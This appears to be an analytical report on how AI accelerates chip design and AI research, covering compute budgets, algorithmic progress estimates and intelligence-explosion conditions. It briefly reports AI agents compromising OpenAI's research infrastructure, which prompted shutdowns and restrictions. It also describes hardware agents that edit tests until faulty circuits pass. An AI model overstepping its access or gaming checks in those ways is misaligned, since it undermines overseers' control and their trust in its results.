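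For this reason, AI probably adds more to computing power through software than through new chips, at least in the short run. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on Jalapeño than kernels written by human experts. If those parts took half of the model's running time (again an invented share), the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. OpenAI also says its team used AI to get three language models outside the original plan running well within two months. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in under two weeks under some conditions, while agents took on more of the kernel work.

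These gains are larger than AlphaEvolve's on FlashAttention, perhaps because engineers had spent years improving FlashAttention and only months on code for a new chip. No independent group has published a comparison of OpenAI's kernels with the expert versions, and the size of the gains depends on how hard the experts tried.

Kernel improvements also run out as programs approach a chip's theoretical speed, unless someone finds a way to do the task with fewer operations. And each new family of models needs new kernels, so some of the AI's work restores efficiency lost in the move to a new model or chip rather than adding to earlier gains.

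AI can also improve the software used to make chips. Google DeepMind says that Substrate, a semiconductor start-up, used AlphaEvolve to make its computational lithography software run several times faster. Substrate used the extra speed to run much larger simulations, so the improvement may lead to better chips later without speeding up the arrival of current ones.

### Forecasts of much faster design

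Sankaralingam (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, makes the boldest forecast in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*. He predicts that within two years, chip architecture research done only by humans will be as obsolete as human chess players competing against computers. He expects the architectural part of a design project to shrink from ten months or more to less than ten weeks. His main argument is that companies seriously consider only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation, out of a practically infinite number, while an automated system could generate and evaluate thousands a week.

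In one of his experiments, a language model received 165 descriptions of problems from published papers, with the solutions removed. It produced a workable mechanism for 95% of the problems and arrived at the published solution for 32%. This suggests that language models are good at inventing mechanisms once someone has stated the problem well. But the published solutions may have been in the model's training data, so it may have recalled some of them instead of working them out. A mechanism that looks workable on paper also needs much more work before it can improve a real chip.

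The analogy with chess is weaker still. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result at the end of each game, whereas a chip architect has to guess what software people will run in several years. Sankaralingam's own example shows the difficulty. He argues that the whole industry overlooked the benefit of using separate chips for the two stages of running a language model, reading the prompt and generating the answer. OpenAI considered this split for Jalapeño but decided against it, because the balance between the two stages keeps changing and specialised chips would often sit idle. Evaluating thousands of designs doesn't settle such a disagreement if the evaluation is based on the wrong forecast of demand.

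Sankaralingam replies that faster design makes forecasting easier, since architects can design for current software. That is a good argument about the design stage, but a chip designed in weeks would still have to be fabricated, and production would ramp up gradually, so the chip would have to suit the software in use at least a year later.

Others in the industry expect smaller but still large gains. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Shibo Chen (2026), an architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, thinks development could take a third of today's time, with many projects finished in six to nine months. He says design problems that used to take weeks to fix now often take days. He gives no data, and he expects manufacturing capacity to become a visible constraint sooner as design speeds up. In *AI+HW 2035*, a roadmap by researchers from universities and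 companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) set a goal, not a forecast, of 1,000 times better efficiency within ten years. That would require doubling efficiency every year through better models, software and chips together. They also say that hardware still takes years to change, while AI takes months.

### What the benchmarks don't measure

The strongest reason to doubt these forecasts is that almost none of the public evidence measures delivered chips. Benchmarks for hardware agents have become more realistic. An early one, VerilogEval, checks whether a generated circuit behaves like a reference version. HWE-Bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real hardware projects, and CLOSER-Bench covers the design process from specification to layout within a fixed budget. But Wang points out that none of this shows that agents can deliver working chips or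 maintain a large design for years.

An agent can do well on such tests and still make a project slower. If it misunderstands an ambiguous requirement, it may write a circuit and a test that share the same mistake, and the circuit will pass. If it can edit the tests, it may change them until a faulty circuit passes. It can also produce more candidate designs than engineers and simulators can check, so good designs wait behind bad ones. All three problems shift work from writing to verification, which already takes roughly half of project time.

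Companies that sell design software report large gains too. Synopsys claims that agents produce checked circuit code up to 50 times faster in a selected task. Cadence and Siemens have also announced agents for writing or verifying circuits. Wang warns against multiplying or even comparing such figures, because the tasks and baselines differ. If a two-year design project spends eight months on circuit code, a 50-fold speedup would cut that work to about five days, but the whole project would still take about 16 months.

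The forecasts could be tested properly if chip companies published, for projects with and without AI agents, how long each took from start to volume production and how many versions it needed before one was good enough to sell. Even Jalapeño, the best-documented case, has needed more than one version. A revision that OpenAI expects to do about 25% more work per watt was in the fab by August 2026.

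## How does more computing power speed up AI research?

Like a faster kernel, a more efficient training method lets a company do more with the chips it already has. Finding such improvements takes compute as well as people, so a company with more chips may find them sooner.

Developers spend research compute in three ways. Training compute is used to train the final model, which they release. Experimental compute covers the earlier work of training small models to compare ideas and trying different mixtures of data, as well as larger runs that fail or are never made public. Inference compute runs AI systems that write code, launch experiments and interpret the results, and it also covers answering customers' questions. Experiments and AI assistants help researchers learn, while the final run mostly applies what they have already learned.

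### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors put its spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a 2024 total of $5 billion.

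Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, out of roughly $500 million for all final runs. Even at the top of every range, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, or about a quarter of the $5 billion spent on research compute. The exact percentage is uncertain, but OpenAI almost certainly used most of its research compute for something other than these final runs.

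The labels "research" and "training" can easily mislead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) took OpenAI's research compute to be a third of its training compute, based on the ratio in the press reports. But the $3 billion that OpenAI called "training" is about six times what the final runs seem to have cost, so most of it must have gone to trial runs, unreleased models and other preparation.

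Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the cost of training the models each company had released. They estimated the cost of a training run by dividing its number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. For example, a run of 10^24 operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s working at a quarter of their peak speed, and would cost about $2.2 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour.

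The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, had much better data on its own open models, OLMo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how many hours the institute's GPUs spent on each stage of the project.

| Developer | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
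| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| OLMo 3, whole project | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. The OLMo 3 figure leaves out another 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate training data on a different type of chip. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

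Still, four very different projects spent most of their compute on preparation. The share may also be rising, since development took only about half of the compute for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages a model now goes through. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, then on selected data, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own settings to choose. For OLMo 3, experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the compute in the first stage, where the final run is very large, and over 90% in all the later stages of post-training.

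### AI systems as users of research compute

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes to AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets these systems use, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, that share must have started at 1% or less. It could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to a substantial part of the total.

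OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

These agents compete with experiments for chips, but they also create more demand for experiments. If an agent can write the code for a trial run in an hour, a researcher can start more trial runs in a week. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest recorded level in August 2026. OpenAI says its available compute had also grown a lot, so the increase could come from better agents, more chips or both. The company expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

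### Algorithms that work better at scale

More compute can also make existing algorithms more valuable. Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain that estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

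Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by testing each improvement separately. They replaced one component of a small modern language model with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the complete modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one because the improvements partly overlapped. Including rough estimates from other research for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

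They then trained models of different sizes and found that one change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, became more valuable as compute increased. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer processes all the words in parallel and compares each with the others. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much.

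Suppose, for example, that a new design is 8 times as efficient as the old one for a small model, and that its advantage doubles whenever compute increases tenfold. For a model with a million times the compute, the same design is 512 times as efficient as the old one (8 × 2^6). A developer that can afford only the small model gains a factor of 8.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to the largest models of 2023 and attribute a factor of 352 to transformers, 3.7 to a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and 2.6 to the remaining changes they included. The total is about 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on size, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

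Over eleven years, a 76-fold gain is about 1.5x a year, and a 3,360-fold gain is about 2.1x a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as 1.5x at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. But 2.5x is the rate Ho's 22,000-fold gain would imply over the same period, so 2.1x seems a better description of what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. At either rate, large developers gained much more from the same published ideas than small ones did.

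This makes it harder to separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to more compute. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so an architecture whose advantage increases with scale would have looked like steady algorithmic progress even if researchers had discovered nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. The transformers' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant when measured against an ordinary transformer.

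The frontier figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Few researchers have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better than the curves suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than the factor of 352.

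Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may have a different cause: researchers found algorithms that suit large models because they expected their compute to keep growing. If it had stopped growing, they might have looked harder for methods that suit small models. If this explanation is right, the past rate of progress at small scale would underestimate what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of hardware.

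### Discovering an idea and profiting from it

Researchers may not need a lot of compute to discover an algorithm, even if it needs a lot to be useful. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known advances by the amount of compute at which they help most. They classed transformers as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many specialised parts for each word. The compute-independent advances included FlashAttention, the kernel that AlphaEvolve later sped up, and a better way of encoding word order.

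"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, reports that its largest model took 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train. That is less than a five-hundredth of the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for a frontier model in 2023. The transformer's inventors needed enough compute to see that it worked, but far less than the amount that later made it so valuable.

Sanderson and colleagues tested their classification on small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent changes together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline in the larger ones. This fits their theory, but they didn't test models large enough for the compute-dependent changes to help. The classification is also debatable, since they treat mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent with a roughly sevenfold gain, whereas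 Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain at every scale.

The experiment shows how a developer with little compute could miss an important idea. A researcher who could train only the smaller models would have measured a loss and probably abandoned the method. Someone with more compute or a good theoretical reason might have continued.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute that went into developing 36 innovations in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if their developers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

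But counting innovations gives a small improvement as much weight as a large one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two changes produced most of the gain, half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress. Barnett's limits also apply to developing an idea, not to using it, so a laboratory with eight H100s could invent something that is useful only to a company with 100,000.

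### When experiments become scarcer

Some ideas need a test at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu define the number of such near-frontier experiments a developer can afford as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

When x = 1, this is the number of times the largest training run fits into the compute available for research. A larger x means researchers can learn the same thing from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000.

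According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, and the compute used to train leading models has grown 4–5x a year. If a developer's research compute grows 3.3x in a year and its largest training run grows 5x, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run falls to 3.3/5 = 0.66, or about two thirds, of the previous year's number, even though it has more than three times the compute.

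The table continues this for three years, starting with enough research compute for ten full-size runs. One unit of compute is the amount used by the first year's largest run.

| Year | Research compute | Largest run | Full-size experiments | Experiments at 1/1,000 of the largest run | Experiments at a fixed size of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 33 | 5 | 6.6 | 6,600 | 33,000 |
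| 2 | 109 | 25 | 4.4 | 4,400 | 109,000 |
| 3 | 359 | 125 | 2.9 | 2,900 | 359,000 |

Better algorithms don't help with this shortage. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, it makes the final run and the experiments more productive by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

How much small experiments help depends on whether they have to grow along with the largest run. If researchers can always learn enough from a run a thousandth of the size of the largest one, they can run a thousand times as many experiments as they could at full size, but the number still falls by a third every year. To keep it constant, they would have to learn from a fraction that also shrinks by about a third every year. If experiments of a fixed size remain informative however large the final model gets, the number researchers can run grows 3.3x a year.

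Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a much larger model will perform. This works well for some questions but has also misled people. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used this approach to work out how to divide compute between model size and training data. Their rule gave large models too little data, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, following the old rule would have wasted almost three quarters of a developer's training compute.

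In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the evidence on whether experiments have to grow along with final training runs as mixed. Barnett's catalogue of innovations gives some reason to think experiments can grow more slowly. Among the innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed doubled each year, while the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold, so the experiments became smaller relative to the largest runs. However, the catalogue only covers methods used in two openly described models, and companies may keep their most expensive discoveries secret.

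The number of near-frontier experiments doesn't have to fall every year, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. By this measure, OpenAI could run more full-size experiments than before. At the growth rates in the table, the largest run would also need as much compute as all the experiments combined after about five and a half years. Developers would have to slow the growth of their final runs well before then or give up most of their experiments.

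### What researchers would do with more compute

The most direct way to learn how much compute speeds up AI research would be to ask researchers, or to give some teams more compute and measure the effect. Cunningham and colleagues say the field still needs both kinds of data. In the survey they propose, research managers would make informed guesses about how much more progress they could make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. If managers said that twice the compute would make progress 20% faster, the elasticity would be about 0.26.

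AI developers' budgets give some indication of how much their managers think compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up nearly all the rest, the budget-share rule used for chip companies gives an elasticity of research effort to compute of up to two thirds. An elasticity of 0.2 already looked high for chip designers, so AI research probably depends on compute much more directly. But this estimate may be too high, because developers who expect compute to be decisive may be spending too much on it.

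In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through something close to an experiment on how compute affects research. On July 20, it shut down part of its training system after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply. Outsiders can't compare how much useful research its teams produced before and during this period, because OpenAI reported only the compute. Even with those figures, the effect of compute would have been hard to isolate, because researchers were also busy adapting to new security rules.

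A second restriction, on August 7, applied only to Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. They evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, which suggests a shortage of compute. But like Intel's busy design computers, this is only weak evidence that more compute would speed up progress much.

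### DeepSeek and other developers with less compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the best-known example of a company achieving a lot with little compute. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, trained in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta spent on the largest Llama 3.1 model, using better chips. DeepSeek's model performed as well or better with about an eleventh of the chip time.

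Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it covers only the training of the final model. If DeepSeek had divided its compute as the Allen Institute did for OLMo 3, the whole project would have taken almost 16 million GPU-hours. That is still modest for a leading model, but too much for a small team with a few spare machines. Part of the gap also comes from the design of Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its parameters for every word, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only a fraction.

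DeepSeek also had the advantage of coming later. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can save on experiments. Knowing that something is possible helps, and a follower can also read what the leaders publish, listen to rumours, study how their models behave, or train its own model on those models' answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or to Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

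If followers skip many experiments in this way, they should be able to use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are so wide. Followers might also be skipping many experiments but using the saved compute to run different ones.

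DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a developer can reach a known level of performance with much less compute than the first company used, but weaker evidence that the developer could have got there first. Not all of DeepSeek's efficiency came from copying, because it also contributed its own ideas. In 2024 its researchers reported that their version of mixture-of-experts matched a conventional Llama model with 40% of the compute.

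DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seems to think that chips still matter despite clever algorithms. He said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has an obvious interest in getting those bans lifted, but he also runs the company that people most often cite as proof that compute matters less than they thought.

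## Can AI research speed up while the amount of hardware stays fixed?

If an AI developer stopped receiving new chips, its supply of AI labour could still grow, because a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. But the developer would have no additional chips for testing all those researchers' ideas.

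Under the growth rule, progress would still accelerate if the loop strength of AI software exceeded 1 with hardware and human staff held constant. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for years of progress compressed into months or less. Progress could easily meet the loose definition without meeting the strict one.

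### How well labour can replace compute

Much of the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let R be research effort, C the compute for experiments, L research labour and σ the elasticity of substitution. If labour and compute have equal weight, the standard formula is

R = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of C × L. Suppose C, L and R start at 1, and L grows while C stays fixed.

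| Labour multiplied by | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on labour and half on experiments. Even if the labour becomes 100 times faster, the experiments still take just as long, so the project can never go more than twice as fast. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, though it can be high, and there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

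The first row shows why the question is so hard to settle. When labour doubles, the three elasticities give nearly the same answer, so a company that doubled its staff and measured the result would struggle to tell which elasticity was right. The answers differ enormously only for larger changes, which nobody has observed.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

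A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the increase should be larger when compute can more easily replace labour. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, a 1% rise in the relative wage raises compute per employee by σ%. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and companies used much more of it per employee. From this pattern they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute for each other.

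The second model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can afford. These experiments get more expensive as models grow, even though each calculation gets cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

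To see what each estimate implies, let A be algorithmic efficiency and β the rate at which progress gets harder, as it was for chips. Whitfill and Wu use an equation that, in this notation, is

dA/dt = aR^λA^(1−β)

Here λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, the labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies grows in proportion to A. The table gives the resulting long-run loop strength, where w is the weight of compute in research. The last column uses the invented values β = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and w = 0.5.

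| Elasticity of substitution | Loop strength | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 − β | 0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | 1 − β + (1 − w)λ | 0.85 |
| Above 1 | 1 − β + λ | 1.2 |

Only the last case in the example gives an explosion. When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops mattering, so an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But if β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers would already produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider "fairly implausible". Their first estimate therefore leaves an explosion possible, while their second practically rules it out.

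### Why the data can't decide between them

Neither estimate is reliable, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, a ratio that was probably wrong even for OpenAI in 2024.

This assumption nearly invalidates the second model. If the ratio is always one third, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so a method that compares changes in labour with changes in experiments has only the changes in labour to use. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

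The regression shows the same problem in another way. It models research compute per employee using relative wages and training compute. Research compute is training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides. Moving it to one side leaves only the number of employees to explain. The −0.10 therefore comes from how headcount varied with relative wages among companies with similar training runs. The headcounts also include sales and office staff, because the source doesn't separate them from researchers.

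The first model uses the same invented figures for research compute, but they affect it less. Its estimate of 2.58 also depends on the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the drop from 2.58 to 0.89 crosses the threshold that decides whether an explosion is possible.

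Even so, an elasticity of 0.89 would allow progress to speed up enormously before it hit the limit that mathematically prevents an explosion. With equal weights, multiplying labour by 100 would raise research effort about sevenfold, and no increase in labour could raise it more than about 325-fold.

Also, the companies in the data kept adding compute faster than staff. A huge AI workforce on fixed chips would have far less experimental compute per researcher than any of these companies ever had, so an elasticity estimated from them may not hold for such a large change in the opposite direction.

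### Davidson's case that compute is not a tight limit

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, is among the main proponents of the view that AI labour could work around a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the basic argument as being that better researchers choose more promising ideas and design experiments more carefully, so they need fewer tests for each discovery. They refer readers to Davidson for a summary of the debate.

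Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, add that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research could plausibly improve this. AI researchers might then learn as much from an experiment as people now learn from one ten times as large. With σ = 0.5, 100 times the labour raises research effort only 1.98-fold. If each chip also supported ten times as many useful experiments, research effort would rise about 18-fold.

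There is a good but partial answer to this. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed improvement in extrapolation doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It raises the ceiling once, and progress then slows as it approaches the new ceiling. To sustain an acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same compute. Small experiments can also mislead, as they did OpenAI in 2020. Davidson's argument therefore makes a large speed-up plausible even if compute and labour are poor substitutes for each other, but it doesn't show that the speed-up would keep growing.

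The months it takes to train a new model could also limit the speedup, however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could shorten the training with more efficient methods, or could repeatedly improve one model through further training and better tools, an approach Davidson and others examined in 2023. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

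In a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, some research tasks are hard to automate, but progress could still explode if automation advances fast enough. The model lets AI improve hardware as well as software, though, so it doesn't show whether that could happen with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect and say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

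### The return to AI software research

Even if Davidson is right that compute doesn't limit research, an explosion still requires each improvement to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner. When σ is above 1, the condition in the table simplifies to λ/β > 1. This ratio, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

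For chips the return was about 5, but faster computers added only a little to the work of chip engineers. If AI research were fully automated, though, doubling the AI's efficiency would double the research workforce, so the return would only have to exceed 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several estimates of this return with his own.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
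|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The language-model figure and the first computer-vision figure come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Using these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

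But most of the ranges include values below 1, and it is a big assumption that nothing else would get in the way. If σ were exactly 1 and compute had half the weight in research, the return would have to exceed 2 for an explosion, because doubling labour would raise research effort by only about 41%. None of the central estimates in the table is that high. Compute's weight would have to be below about 17% at a return of 1.2, or below about 47% at a return of 1.9.

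The estimates may also attribute progress to labour that came from compute. Tadepalli, for example, measures research effort by the number of staff at AI companies, which grew about 2.3x a year, but the companies' compute was growing too. If both contributed, adding labour while the number of chips stays fixed would produce less progress than his estimate implies. Using the threefold yearly growth in total research effort that Cunningham and colleagues assume would lower his estimated return from 1.07, just above break-even, to 0.84, clearly below it.

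### Cunningham and colleagues' calculation

These estimates ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough today. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability

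They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines models' results from many tests. For the first quantity they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. For the third they use the historical relationship in which multiplying training compute by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the index. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute.

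The second quantity is unknown, but it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, to reach the threshold. This means one extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

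Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a baseline. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Studies hadn't clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive, and in one influential experiment it slowed experienced programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

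A year's tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. At 9% per point, that multiplies research effort by about 1.9, but the next tripling takes three times the effort. Without more staff or chips, progress would therefore slow down. To meet the threshold, the gain over 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold instead of fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to misjudge how much AI helps them, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't do research four times as fast if the experiments take as long as before. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI tools improved a lot, and the latest points may well have added more than the first ones. The newest models could therefore be near or past the threshold even if the average is below it.

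The threshold is no more certain than the 9%, because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that differ widely. The table repeats Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for four of the estimates they list, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
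| 1.5x (small models only) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3x (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | 1.14 | 14% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At a gain of 10x a year, the 9% estimate would already exceed the threshold. But research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. For example, OpenAI's use of AI for internal coding took up a rapidly growing share of its research compute in 2026. The 10x figure is therefore not a reason to think an explosion has begun. Still, the conclusion that AI research is below the threshold depends on which published numbers are used, and Cunningham and colleagues can't yet settle that choice.

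They describe a second way to estimate the missing quantity, from the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. Older research suggests that making AI systems one point more capable is worth about as much to a developer as running 15–30% more copies. Multiplying this by the spending share gives the effect of one point on total research effort. With the 30% figure, AI systems would have to account for at least half of research spending to reach the threshold, and with the 15% figure even 100% would fall just short. No company publishes this share. The 15–30% range combines two separate studies of different tasks and older models, so this is only a rough check, but it makes a 9% effect look rather high for companies that still spend most of their research money on staff and experiments.

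The calculation leaves out the extra chips that income from better AI could buy, which is appropriate for a question about fixed hardware. It also ignores the finding that some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. If progress continues to depend on such algorithms, it would slow down once compute stopped growing, even with unlimited research labour. Data could also limit progress. Finally, the calculation uses a single number for capability, but AI might get much better at speeding up code, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at inventing new kinds of model.

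### Cheaper AI or more capable AI

Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, separates two kinds of improvement that the other models combine. Efficiency is how much work a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. In most earlier models, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

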